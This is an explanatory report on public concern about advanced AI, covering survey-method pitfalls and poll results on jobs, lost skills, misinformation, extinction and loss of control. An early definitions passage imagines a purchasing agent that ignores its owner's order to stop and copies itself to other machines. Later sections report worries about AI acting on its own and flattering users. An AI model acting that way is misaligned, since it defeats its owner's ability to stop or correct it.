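# Why People Worry About Advanced AI: The Evidence on What Drives Public Concern

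## What public concern about AI is and how its causes can be measured

Public concern about artificial intelligence (AI) is the worry that people in general, rather than specialists, express about what AI systems do now or may do in future. In most countries where pollsters have asked, a majority say they worry. Researchers agree much less about why. Proposed causes include everyday harms such as fraud and lost jobs, fear that machines will escape human control, distrust of the companies involved, news coverage, fiction, and internet lore such as Roko's basilisk, a 2010 argument that a future AI might punish people who knew of it and did not help create it.

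Part of the disagreement comes from confusing three measurements. A poll can measure how worried people are, for instance on a scale from "not at all" to "very". It can also measure salience, which is how readily a worry comes to mind unprompted. Neither result shows what caused the worry, which has to be measured separately. For example, a person may be very worried about AI, think first of fake videos, and have started worrying when a relative lost a translation job. Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found that researchers often use "perception", "attitude", "opinion", "acceptance" and "trust" interchangeably. But someone can accept AI at work and use it daily while distrusting the firm that sells it.

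### What people may have in mind

Advanced AI means systems at least as capable as today's strongest models, including hypothetical ones that surpass humans. The term includes an assistant that can do a day's programming work from one instruction, but not a spam filter. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans in essentially all domains. A chess program on a phone can beat every grandmaster, but it can only play chess. A superintelligence would have a comparable lead in science, business and persuasion.

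Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects. When a flood destroys a town, people from elsewhere can help rebuild it, but after an existential catastrophe there would be nobody left to rebuild, or the survivors would be unable to recover.

Misuse is harm that people cause with AI that does what they want, as when a fraudster clones a grandchild's voice and calls the grandparents to ask for money. Loss of control occurs when AI systems act against human wishes in ways that people cannot correct. Suppose a shopkeeper's purchasing agent (a program that acts on its own) keeps ordering stock after the shopkeeper tells it to stop. This is a malfunction if closing the account stops the orders, but it is loss of control if the agent has copied itself to other machines and keeps ordering from there.

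Official definitions of "loss of control" differ on how severe the situation must be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, reserves the term for systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers instead to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) concludes that the two definitions conflict, since the expert report's covers only cases where recovery would be very difficult and costly, if possible at all. A survey respondent who agrees that humans could lose control of AI might have either situation in mind.

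The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies job losses as a systemic risk rather than as misuse or loss of control. Systemic risks arise from the widespread use of AI, even when nobody abuses it and it works as intended. Surveys rarely explain these distinctions to respondents. In the review by Biały and colleagues, the largest group of studies asked about AI in general, and almost none of the empirical work covered artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level ability across most tasks. Much of the evidence therefore concerns whatever respondents thought of as "AI" when they were surveyed.

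### Open questions, prompted questions and forced choices

An open question, such as "What, if anything, worries you about AI?", lets respondents answer in their own words. A prompted question names a worry and asks how far they share it. A forced choice makes them pick one worry over another. The format can change the results substantially. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* gives an example from a poll taken just after the 2008 US presidential election, which asked voters which one issue had mattered most to them. The economy was the answer of 58% of those who heard a list of five issues, compared with 35% of those who heard no list. Only 8% of those who heard the list gave an answer that was not on it, compared with 43% of those who did not hear it.

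Suppose 70% of one sample agree that they worry about AI escaping human control, while only 10% of a matching sample mention that worry when an open question asks what bothers them about AI. Both figures can be right. The 70% includes people who have worried about it for years, people who find it plausible once asked, and people who would agree with almost any statement. The 10% leaves out people who would worry about it on reflection but thought first of their job.

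Acquiescence bias is the tendency to agree with a statement almost regardless of what it says. According to Pew Research Center, it is stronger among less educated and less informed respondents, and stronger again when an interviewer is present. A question such as "Do you agree that AI is dangerous?" therefore tends to overstate concern, and to do so more for some groups than others. Asking respondents to choose between two opposed statements works better. Asking whether the benefits of AI outweigh its risks suggests a trade-off, and *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024), a critique of surveys in AI research, lists this framing among the sources of bias. It also warns about nuances of translation, which complicate any ranking of countries by how worried their people are.

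Open questions avoid planting an idea, but they miss worries that people hold and do not think of in the moment. In 2024, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to list three likely causes of human extinction. Its researchers suggested two reasons why people might pick AI from a list more readily than they volunteer it. The idea may never have occurred to them, yet seem plausible once they see it. Or they may have thought of it but feared looking silly, and seeing it listed makes it feel acceptable to choose. The researchers also pointed out that mentioning an outcome does not show how likely the person thinks it is. Open questions also take more effort to answer, and Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates* notes that more people skip them. However, Geer (1991), in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure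 "Salient" Issues?*, tested experimentally whether open answers reflect the concerns that matter to respondents, and found that on balance they do.

Forced-choice questions rank people's worries but don't measure how strong they are. Someone terrified of both job losses and rogue machines can give the same answer as someone mildly bothered by both. The ranking also depends on how the pollster words the options. Pew Research Center reports that in January 2002, 52% of Americans wanted the president to focus on domestic policy and 34% on foreign policy. When the pollsters replaced "foreign policy" with "the war on terrorism", 33% chose domestic policy and 52% chose the war on terrorism. The share of people choosing "losing jobs" might well change as much depending on whether the alternative is "AI taking over" or "AI systems that people cannot switch off". Rethink Priorities noticed that limiting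 the number of answers can also make a group seem unusually worried about a less obvious risk, because people who care little about a popular risk have room to choose another.

Earlier questions affect the answers to later ones in all three formats. In a December 2008 Pew poll, 88% of Americans who had just rated President Bush said they were dissatisfied with the state of the country, compared with 78% of those who had not. An open question about AI that follows a dozen questions on killer robots will draw many answers about killer robots, so a question's place in the questionnaire matters about as much as its wording.

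### Who answers

A survey's accuracy also depends on who answers it. In a probability sample, researchers draw addresses or telephone numbers at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population. A probability-based panel recruits people this way and surveys them repeatedly, while an opt-in panel consists of volunteers who came through advertisements or reward websites. Researchers then weight the answers to make the sample better match the population. If young men make up 5% of the sample but 10% of the population, each young man's answer counts double. Weighting can correct only for traits that the researchers measured, and worry about technology may be related to traits they didn't measure. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared six US samples, all weighted by the same method, with official statistics. The average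 error was 2.6 percentage points for the probability panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples, whose error rose to 11.2 points for adults under 30. Much of the opt-in error appeared to come from careless respondents who say "yes" to whatever they see, and such people would be counted as worried if they were given a prompted question about AI. Probability panels include too many politically engaged people, and all three in the study overstated voter turnout by 8 or 9 points.

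AI is also a possible source of bad survey data, since chatbots can fill in online questionnaires. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes an analysis by the survey company Prolific in which fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 suppliers looked machine-written, compared with 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace. Prolific sells survey samples and has not released its detection tool to outside researchers. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that such infiltration is technically possible, objects that nobody can verify the result.

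### Stated reasons and drivers

Psychologists have long doubted that asking people why they worry reveals the cause. A stated reason is what a person says makes them worried. A driver is something that raises or lowers concern, according to evidence beyond the person's own account. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. In one of their best-known examples, summarised in MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, passers-by judged the quality of clothing laid out in a row and heavily favoured the item on the far right. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everybody denied its influence when asked directly.

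In later experiments, participants chose between two options, the experimenter secretly swapped them, and the participants then explained a choice they had never made. Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, compared the wording of these explanations with explanations of real choices and found very few differences. A fluent, sensible explanation is therefore poor evidence that the stated reason influenced the choice.

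Stated reasons still have some value as evidence. Silber, Zuell and Kuehnel (2020), in *What Can We Learn From Open Questions in Surveys?*, studied Germans who did not vote in 2013 and found that their reasons matched their answers to separate closed questions and helped to predict voting. The link was stronger when people explained what they had already done than when they explained what they intended to do. Before the election, 30% blamed self-serving parties and 10% cited circumstances such as illness or lack of time. In a separate sample after the election, about 11% blamed parties and 27% cited circumstances. Fears about advanced AI concern things that mostly have not happened yet, so they seem closer to the weaker case, in which people explained their intentions.

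Pollsters often ask people whether an event made them more or less worried. Graham and Coppock (2021) showed in *Asking About Attitude Change* why this misleads. In a 2017 poll on the Senate candidate Roy Moore, 29% of Alabama voters said that allegations of sexual misconduct made them more likely to support him. Graham and Coppock interpreted this as voters reporting that they supported Moore anyway, even though the question asked whether their support had changed. Letting people state their current opinion first considerably reduced this exaggeration of change. Asking them what they would think if they had never heard the news gave more accurate results, though people still sometimes guess wrong. Similarly, someone who says a film or a headline made them more afraid of AI may only mean that they are afraid of it.

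### What would show a cause

Researchers want to measure how much a possible driver, such as a news report, changes a person's worry. Let Y(1) be the person's worry after exposure to the driver and Y(0) the same person's worry without it. The effect is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both for one person at one time, and research designs differ in how they fill in the missing value.

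A randomised experiment is the best way to measure whether something causes worry about AI. Researchers randomly assign people to see a report or not, so the two groups should otherwise differ only by chance, and the difference in their average worry estimates the report's average effect. For example, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) tested language that describes AI in human terms. Participants read packets of text and then rated their agreement with statements about humans losing control to AI. But ten minutes of reading in a survey is much less exposure than years of headlines, and an effect may fade by the following week. An experiment can show that something raises worry, but not how much of the existing worry it produced.

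Measuring opinion before and after a real event is more realistic. Ideally, researchers interview the same people both times, with identical wording, and see whose answers changed. More often, an event happens during a survey, and they compare people who answered before it with people who answered after. In *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design*, Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández set out two conditions for attributing the difference to the event. First, nothing else that could affect the answers may have changed at the same time. The 2016 terrorist attack in Nice fell on Bastille Day, so any shift in French opinion might be partly due to the national holiday. Second, the later respondents must resemble the earlier ones, which they won't if interviewers finish one region before moving to the next. Even when both conditions hold, the comparison measures the combined effect of the event and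 the reactions to it, such as government statements and the tone of news coverage.

False positives are common with this design. *Type I Error Inflation in Unexpected Event During Survey Designs* reports more than 45 million placebo tests, which look for effects where there should be none, on survey data from 40 countries. The standard methods should find a spurious effect 5% of the time, but they found one more than twice as often. A single before-and-after shift in worry about AI is therefore a reason to look for a second case.

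A correlation with controls is the weakest evidence of a cause. For example, researchers find that people who follow AI news worry more, and check that the pattern holds among people of the same age, education and politics. Even then, worry may lead people to seek out the news, or an anxious temperament that nobody measured may explain both. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), which presents a recurring US survey of attitudes to AI, acknowledges that its data can show little about causality. Most of the field has the same limitation. Of the studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed, nearly 60% relied on ordinary surveys and 12.4% on survey experiments.

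## The reasons people give: skills, jobs, misinformation and misuse

Americans who explain in their own words why they think AI is risky most often say it will make people lazy, dependent or less able to think. When pollsters offer a list of worries instead, job losses or misinformation rank first. The surveys all date from June to December 2025, a short time for a large change of opinion, so most of the difference probably comes from how the researchers asked.

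### Answers in people's own words

Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reports a June 2025 survey of 5,023 US adults from Pew's probability-based panel. 57% rated the risks of AI for society as "high" or "very high". In one half of the sample, Pew asked the 1,515 people who chose those ratings for their main reason. Researchers sorted the answers into categories, and an answer that mentioned two things counted in both.

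Of these people, 27% said that AI erodes human abilities and connections, 18% mentioned its effect on accurate information, 17% doubted that people could control it, and 11% feared that people would use it for crime and other bad purposes. One woman in her thirties said that overcoming hardship is "essential to forming our character". A teacher was afraid that children would hand over their curiosity and critical thinking to machines.

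The detailed results in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel W173* (2025) show that the largest category was mostly about thinking. 22% of respondents said AI makes people too dependent, lazy or less inclined to think, while 2% mentioned a loss of social connection. In the information category, more people worried about telling what is real (11%) than about AI's mistakes (3%). Respondents also cited job loss (9%), privacy and security (3%), the environment (2%) and inequality (2%). Another 16% gave no answer.

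These percentages describe only people who rate the risks as high. The 27% equals about 15% of all adults (27% of 57%), and the figure for job loss equals about 5%. Pew did not ask the 26% who rated the risks as medium for their reasons, which may be different.

The order of the questions may also have made the leading answers more common. In Pew's published list, the open-ended question comes after questions about whether respondents could tell AI-made pictures and text from human work, how much control they had over AI in their own lives, and whether using AI would make people worse at doing things on their own. Those topics closely match the three most common reasons. None of the earlier questions on the list mentioned jobs.

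Other questions also show worry about skills. In the same survey, 51% were very or extremely concerned that people would get worse at doing things on their own. Pew found that 53% expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, while 16% expected an improvement. For forming meaningful relationships, the figures were 50% and 5%. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Pasquini, 2026) reports that 47% of Americans think AI will make relationships between patients and doctors worse, while 10% think it will improve them. Few people volunteer the loss of human connection as their main reason for concern, but about half agree with it when a pollster brings it up.

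An earlier open-ended question produced a different ranking. Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022) asked Americans in November 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. The 37% who were more concerned then gave their main reason. The most common was job loss (19%), followed by privacy, surveillance and hacking (16%) and the loss of human connection and qualities (12%). Only 7% said people would rely on AI too much.

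The two surveys are compatible with a real shift in concern from jobs to skills, but they can't show how large it was, because Pew changed both the question and the group who answered it. In 2021 it asked people about their feelings towards AI in daily life, and in 2025 about risks to society. The groups differed because someone can rate the risks as high and still be as excited as concerned. Chatbots may have contributed to any shift, since ChatGPT appeared a year after the 2021 survey. A typical example of AI in 2021 was a program that recognised speech or pictures, whereas by 2025 students could have an essay written in seconds.

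### Choosing from a list

The largest list-based survey comes from Anthropic (2026), which develops the AI model Claude. The polling firm YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over online in November and December 2025 for Anthropic's Public Record series. Respondents saw 20 possible harms, flagged each one that concerned them personally, and rated how worried they were on a five-point scale. 64% were at least "somewhat worried" about job loss, 56% about cognitive dependency (becoming unable to think for oneself) and 52% about misinformation.

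No other harm on the list worried a majority. Criminal use and surveillance came next, and AI "going rogue" came last at 27%, according to a chart reproduced in The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*. Job loss ranked first in every state, from 71% in Iowa to 57% in Mississippi. The national margin of error is 0.6 percentage points, but it accounts only for random sampling error, and members of YouGov's online panel may worry more or less than other people.

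Misinformation was the most common concern in Verasight's *What worries people about AI* (2026). Verasight published the page in May 2026 but surveyed its 1,519 US adults in September 2025, before the Public Record. It found that 86% were at least somewhat concerned about misinformation in AI output, 82% about AI taking jobs, 81% about bias and 67% about humans forming relationships with AI. Fifty-eight percent were very or extremely concerned about misinformation. Respondents were much more likely to express concern about these particular problems than to report general anxiety, with 50% agreeing that they felt anxious about the rise of AI and 22% disagreeing.

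Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes research and tools on reasoning and psychology, ran a smaller study with a longer list of concerns. *What concerns people about AI?* by Travis M. reports that 403 Americans rated 16 concerns in October 2025, one at a time and in random order, from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Misinformation came first, followed by scams and manipulation, then authoritarian control. Job loss was fourth and superintelligence thirteenth. The possible suffering of AI systems came last and was the only item with an average below "somewhat concerned". With so few participants, many neighbouring items could easily swap places. The top three were clearly ahead of everything from fifth place down, but the confidence interval for job loss overlapped with theirs.

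Clearer Thinking also tested whether a fuller description makes a worry more alarming. Half of the participants read one sentence about each concern, and the other half read the same sentence plus a longer text with examples, such as a scammer who clones a child's voice to get money from a parent. The second group's average was 0.14 points higher on the five-point scale, a difference that was not statistically significant. With about 200 people per group, a small effect could have gone undetected, but vivid detail evidently does not explain why worries rank so differently across surveys.

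### What Claude users told an AI interviewer

For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries during one week in December 2025. It asked open-ended questions about what they wanted from AI, whether AI had helped them get it, and whether AI could develop in ways that went against their hopes or values. Claude then classified the answers, and one interview could count under several concerns. People expressed 2.3 concerns on average, and about 11% expressed none.

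Unreliability was the most common concern, raised in 26.7% of interviews, followed by jobs and the economy (22.3%) and the loss of human autonomy (21.9%). Cognitive atrophy, meaning the decline of skills and critical thinking, came up in 16.3%. Weak governance, misinformation, surveillance and malicious use each came up in between 13% and 15%, and existential risk in 6.7%.

Unreliability hardly features in Pew's open answers. It may have come up more in the interview because people had just described what they hoped AI would do for them. Someone who wants AI to take over paperwork will naturally think of invented facts and time wasted on checking as the obstacle. Of those who discussed unreliability as a drawback, 79% had experienced it, whereas most of those who discussed economic displacement expected it but had not yet seen it. Personal experience is therefore another plausible cause of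 the worry about unreliability. The fear for jobs must often come from somewhere else, such as news, colleagues or people's own reasoning about what the technology will do.

The interviews cannot show how common these worries are among the general public. Only 6% of US adults use Claude, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Those who agreed to a long interview are probably keener than most, and Anthropic acknowledges that its sample consists of active users who already find AI valuable. About 67% of them view AI positively overall. Claude also asked the questions and sorted the answers, so a misunderstanding on its part could affect both steps. Some people may hold back criticism of a product that is interviewing them.

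The interviews are more useful for finding worries that pollsters overlook. In 11.7% of them, people complained that AI is too restricted, and in 10.8%, that it flatters users or encourages their delusions. Neither complaint is a separate item on Clearer Thinking's list.

The Public Record has fewer of these problems because YouGov recruited respondents from outside Anthropic's customer base. But Anthropic chose the 20 harms and the definition of "worried", and its announcement links the results to its own policy proposals, so the wording deserves a close look. Some of the findings are unfavorable to the industry, though. Only 15% of respondents trust AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, fewer than trust any other institution listed. The survey is good evidence of which listed harms more Americans worry about, but weaker evidence of how much those harms trouble them.

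### Why the rankings differ

The table shows three common worries in each study. The percentages are not comparable between rows because the questions and respondents differ.

| Study and fieldwork | Format | Job loss | Lost skills or dependence | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, November 2021 | Main reason, in own words | 19% (first) | 7% | Not reported |
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | Main reason, in own words | 9% | 22% (first) | 18%, including AI mistakes |
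| Verasight, September 2025 | Rating of each item | 82% | Not reported | 86% (first) |
| Travis M., October 2025 | Rating of 16 items | Fourth | Not on the list | First |
| Anthropic, Public Record, November–December 2025 | Any number of 20 items | 64% (first) | 56% | 52% |
| Anthropic, user interviews, December 2025 | Open interview | 22% | 16% | 14% |

Some of the disagreement between surveys comes from the answer options. Clearer Thinking did not include lost skills, the most common reason in Pew's 2025 survey, so its participants could not put that worry first. Its list also divides misuse into several items, such as scams, authoritarian control and autonomous weapons, whereas Pew's coders put most answers about bad actors into one category. The same label can also cover different things. Verasight's "misinformation in AI output" includes a chatbot that gets a date wrong, while Clearer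 Thinking described false content and armies of fake accounts that undermine democracy.

The results also depend on how many answers people can give. Pew asked for a main reason, while Anthropic let people flag as many harms as they liked. Suppose that out of 100 people, 60 worry about jobs and 55 about lost skills, but jobs are the main worry of only 10 and lost skills are the main worry of 25. Jobs will lead when people can tick every worry, and skills will lead when they have to name one. A similar pattern probably explains much of the difference between the Public Record and Pew's 2025 results, since many people worry about jobs but few who see high risks put that worry first.

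Rating scales raise the numbers further. In Verasight's survey, 86% were worried about misinformation, compared with 52% in Anthropic's, although both figures include people who were only somewhat worried. Verasight's respondents rated the item directly, while Anthropic's first had to flag it as a personal concern, which probably removed many mild worries.

Answers also depend on whether the question is about society or the respondent's own life. In Clearer Thinking's study, 55% were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, but only 35% about its effects on themselves. Pew's open question was about society, which makes it easier to express worry about other people's minds. The fear of dependency may also be more about others than oneself. In The Public Record, about a fifth of those who worried about dependency said they would feel significant disruption if AI became unavailable tomorrow,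 compared with about a third of those who did not worry. Anthropic concludes that people mostly fear dependency as a future problem. They may also be thinking of their children or students.

Most Americans seem to expect AI to weaken their privacy without treating this as their main reason for concern. Gottfried and colleagues found in February 2026 that 71% of 5,119 US adults expected AI to make their personal information less secure. In the open question eight months earlier, only 3% of those who rated AI's risks as high had mentioned privacy or security. The two surveys asked different groups different questions, but that can hardly account for such a large gap.

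When comparing the surveys from 2025, dates matter less than methods, but dates are becoming more important for views on jobs. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* reports that 71% of Americans in June 2026 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in August 2024. Pew used the same wording both times. If people were asked an open question now, the share naming jobs might well be higher than the 9% of June 2025. However, people who expect fewer jobs do not necessarily worry about it. Someone close to retirement, for example, may expect mass layoffs and feel little personal alarm.

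Pew's figures also allow a rough check on whether fear for jobs drives overall concern. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of adults under 30 who expected fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73%, and the share who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 39% to 55%. Those rises are consistent with a causal link, but among people aged 50 to 64, expectations of job loss rose slightly, from 69% to 72%, while overall concern fell from 56% to 47%. Across the whole population, concern barely changed, from 51% to 52%. If fear for jobs does drive concern, it does so mainly among the young, or other influences have hidden its effect in other age groups.

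### Differences between countries

Pessimism about AI's effect on jobs extends beyond the United States. A Pew survey of 37 countries, reported in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026), found a mix of concern and excitement about AI overall, but pessimism about its effects on jobs and economic inequality.

Anthropic's user interviews offer the widest comparison of the reasons people give in their own words, though the sample's limits apply here too. Unreliability, the economy and autonomy were the top concerns in virtually every region, but regions differed on less common concerns. Western Europeans mentioned surveillance and privacy more than average (17%, compared with 13% worldwide), and people in North America and Oceania were more likely to mention weak governance (18% and 19%, compared with 15%). In East Asia, fewer users than average mentioned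 surveillance (7%) or governance (12%), and more mentioned cognitive atrophy (18%). Users there also mentioned the loss of meaning somewhat more often than elsewhere. Anthropic interprets this as a contrast between Western worries about who controls AI and East Asian worries about what using it does to a person.

That contrast rests on differences of a few percentage points among people who chose to use one company's product. Claude also interpreted answers in 70 languages, and if it handled some languages better than others, that could produce regional differences of this size.

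Worry about jobs was more common in richer regions, coming up in 24.6% of interviews in North America and 22.5% in Western Europe, compared with about 18% in Sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America. Anthropic suggests that AI may not yet have visibly entered many workplaces in poorer regions, where people also have more urgent economic problems. Early users there may also see AI as a way to start a business without much money.

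Some of these gaps reflect differences in how many people worry at all. In Sub-Saharan Africa 18% of users expressed no concern, compared with 8% in North America, and that alone lowers the percentage for almost every individual worry. For example, suppose 82% of one group and 92% of another have some concern, and a quarter of the concerned people in each group mention jobs. Jobs would then be mentioned by 20.5% of the first group and 23% of the second, even though both groups have the same priorities. To compare reasons fairly, we need to look at how worries rank within a region as well as how often they occur.

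### One general worry or many separate ones

Clearer Thinking's data suggest that much of the variation in people's concerns reflects how much they worry about AI in general. Travis M. found that all 16 concerns were positively correlated, so people who worried more than average about one tended to worry more than average about the others. The average correlation was 0.48, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. At that level, answers about one concern, such as scams, would typically account for about 23% (0.48 squared) of the variation in answers about another, such as autonomous weapons.

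Factor analysis shows whether a few underlying quantities can summarise many answers. For example, if students who do well in physics also tend to do well in history and French, a single score for general achievement captures much of the difference between them, although some students will still be unusually good at French. In the AI study, one factor accounted for about half of the variance in people's answers across all 16 concerns.

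This is close to what the average correlation would lead one to expect. If *k* worries all correlate with one another at the same value *r*, the largest component (the single weighted score that captures the most variation) accounts for a share of

(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

of the variance. With *k* = 16 and *r* = 0.48, that comes to 8.2 / 16, or 51%. The dominant factor is therefore another way of describing the same pattern of correlations, and should not count as a second, independent piece of evidence.

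It is less clear what the factor represents. It could be a general distrust of AI that leads people to expect problems wherever it is used. It could be an anxious temperament that would produce similar answers about unrelated subjects, such as food additives. One worry may also lead to another, as when a person who expects mass unemployment begins to fear inequality and concentrated power. Some of the correlation may come from the questionnaire. Participants used the same scale 16 times, and higher numbers always meant more concern, so some people's habit of choosing high numbers, whatever the question, would make the answers correlate. The study did not include comparable questions about other technologies or dangers, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

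The general factor is evidence against each worry having its own cause and its own group of worried people. If job insecurity caused only fear about jobs, and seeing fake videos caused only fear of misinformation, the two fears should be much less correlated, unless the same people had both experiences. The factor also makes it hard to identify a leading cause from correlations alone. Anthropic found that concern about jobs and the economy was the strongest predictor of its users' overall view of AI. That could mean economic fears turn people against AI, or that people who already dislike AI are quicker to mention its economic harms.

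Individual worries may still have separate causes. Half of the variance lies outside the general factor, though some of that will be random error. More conservative participants, for example, were slightly less concerned about inequality and discrimination, but politics was not noticeably related to the other 14 worries. The factor also describes only differences between people. If a wave of layoffs made everyone half a point more worried about jobs, job loss would rise in the ranking, but every correlation would stay the same.

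To show that a worry has its own cause, researchers would need to change one possible cause and measure several worries afterwards. For example, they could ask people to read a story about a voice-cloning fraud. If the readers became more afraid of scams but no more afraid of autonomous weapons or unemployment, the story would have affected a specific worry. If all their fears rose together, it would more likely have changed their view of AI as a whole.

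## Fear of losing control and of extinction: how common and how strong

When asked directly, about three-quarters of Americans say they are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but only about a tenth mention loss of control when explaining in their own words why AI is risky. Results from other surveys fall almost everywhere between these figures, so estimates of how common this fear is depend heavily on how surveys measure it.

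### Direct questions about human survival

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported on September 30 that 38% of US adults were very concerned, and another 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. A quarter were not so concerned or not concerned at all. The question didn't specify how AI would do this, so respondents may have imagined different threats, such as machines that turn on their makers or a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus.

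When a separate question made people choose between these dangers, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Even if everyone in the 33% is among the 73% who fear for human survival, at least 40% of adults have that fear without considering autonomous agents the greater danger. The 73% therefore doesn't measure how many people fear loss of control, and the 33% doesn't either, because someone who chose human misuse may be almost as afraid of the agents.

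*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports on a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults, also conducted in September. About two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, including 17% who were "almost certain", while 22% saw a very small risk or none. The title's "terrified" overstates this result, because people can believe in a danger without feeling much about it. The word "could" is also ambiguous, so some of the 17% may have been judging how powerful AI is rather than predicting the end of humanity.

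"Moderate" may mean 5% to one person and 50% to another. An earlier survey of Americans by Rethink Priorities avoided this by asking for a number. The median answer was a 15% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, but the most common answer was about 1%. Many people who accept that extinction is possible evidently think it very unlikely.

In a CNN/SSRS poll of 1,206 adults on September 16 and 17, 88% were concerned and 12% excited about the possibility that AI will surpass human intelligence (김, 2026, *미국인 10명 중 9명 "AI, 기대보다 우려"*). Nearly as many, 87%, were concerned about the construction of data centres. The 88% may not reflect fear of superintelligence specifically, because results this close suggest that many respondents were expressing a general attitude to AI, much like the general factor in Clearer Thinking's data, rather than assessing each development separately.

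CNN's poll also had no option for mixed feelings. Three-quarters of respondents said AI's rapid growth made them more fearful and concerned than hopeful and excited, according to The Yeshiva World's *AI ANXIETY* (2026). Pew Research Center (2026) offered a middle option in June and found that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 9% were more excited, and 37% were equally concerned and excited. If Pew had removed the middle option and 60% of the people who chose it had chosen concern instead, the share who were more concerned would have risen by 22 points to 74%. The two polls could therefore reflect similar public opinion, although their questions differed slightly and they were conducted three months apart.

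CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. This worry is closer to fear of losing control than Quinnipiac's question about survival is, because it is specifically about AI acting by itself.

The Quinnipiac, Politico, CNN and CBS polls all took place during or just after weeks of public warnings from people in the AI industry, which may have raised concern temporarily. But concern was already high a year earlier. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". That condition makes the statement easy to agree with, since most people would say the same of nuclear power or aviation.

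### Who thinks of AI without a prompt

The longest series of surveys using an open-ended question comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that tries to make the public more aware of existential risk. It asks Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction in the next 100 years, from most to least probable. Anyone who mentions AI, "robots" or "computers" counts as aware of the risk, while "technology" is too vague to count. Otto, writing for the organisation, reports that awareness rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest round.

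The sample was 300 people recruited through Prolific, so random error alone gives the 24% a margin of about 5 percentage points either way. The rise from 12% to 15% could easily be chance, but the rise from 7% to 24% is much too large for that. Otto calls the method rough and notes that some participants contradict themselves or don't take the questions seriously. Otto does not consider the 24% very meaningful by itself, but does consider the upward trend robust. The trend is robust at least for people like those on Prolific, who may have heard about AI earlier and more often than most people.

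The series measures whether AI comes to mind as a possible cause of extinction. It doesn't show that people are afraid, and an answer listed third counts the same as one listed first. In Rethink Priorities' 2024 British survey, which was larger and weighted to match the population, 9% named AI. Far more named climate change (58%), nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction (42%) and cosmic events such as asteroid strikes (25%).

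People can be more likely to name AI as a cause of extinction when they choose from a list. In 2023, about 17% of Britons picked it from a YouGov list, nearly twice the share who named it in response to Rethink Priorities' open question. In the United States, however, the open question produced the higher share. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,128 adult citizens could pick up to three likely causes of extinction from a list, and 16% picked "robots / artificial intelligence", compared with 55% for nuclear war.

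One reason may be that the Observatory asked for three causes, while YouGov's respondents could stop at one, and those who picked any chose about 2.3 on average. YouGov also weighted its sample to match US citizens, and the surveys were run at different times. Open questions tend to give lower figures, but differences between samples can be large enough to reverse this.

When surveys ask directly about AI ending humanity, concern has not risen steadily in every group, even though more people may now think of AI when extinction comes up. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but went from 45% to 44% among conservatives.

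### Losing control without superintelligence

Leo Gao, an AI researcher who blogs as nablatheta, describes in *My hobby* a series of polls bought from an online polling firm. In one that listed specific risks from AI, 57% of respondents were worried about losing control of AI and 56% about job losses and lower wages. More were worried about misinformation and deepfakes (70%), fraud and cybercrime (66%) and privacy (59%), while fewer than 40% were worried about each of military use, bias and inequality. Gao was surprised, having expected loss of control to seem too strange and abstract to worry as many people as jobs did.

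In Anthropic's Public Record survey, AI "going rogue" ranked last of 20 harms at 27%, less than half the figure for job loss. The two surveys used different formats, but the wording may also matter. "Going rogue" suggests a robot rebellion, whereas people can lose control of a technology in more ordinary ways, for instance when companies release products faster than regulators can check them.

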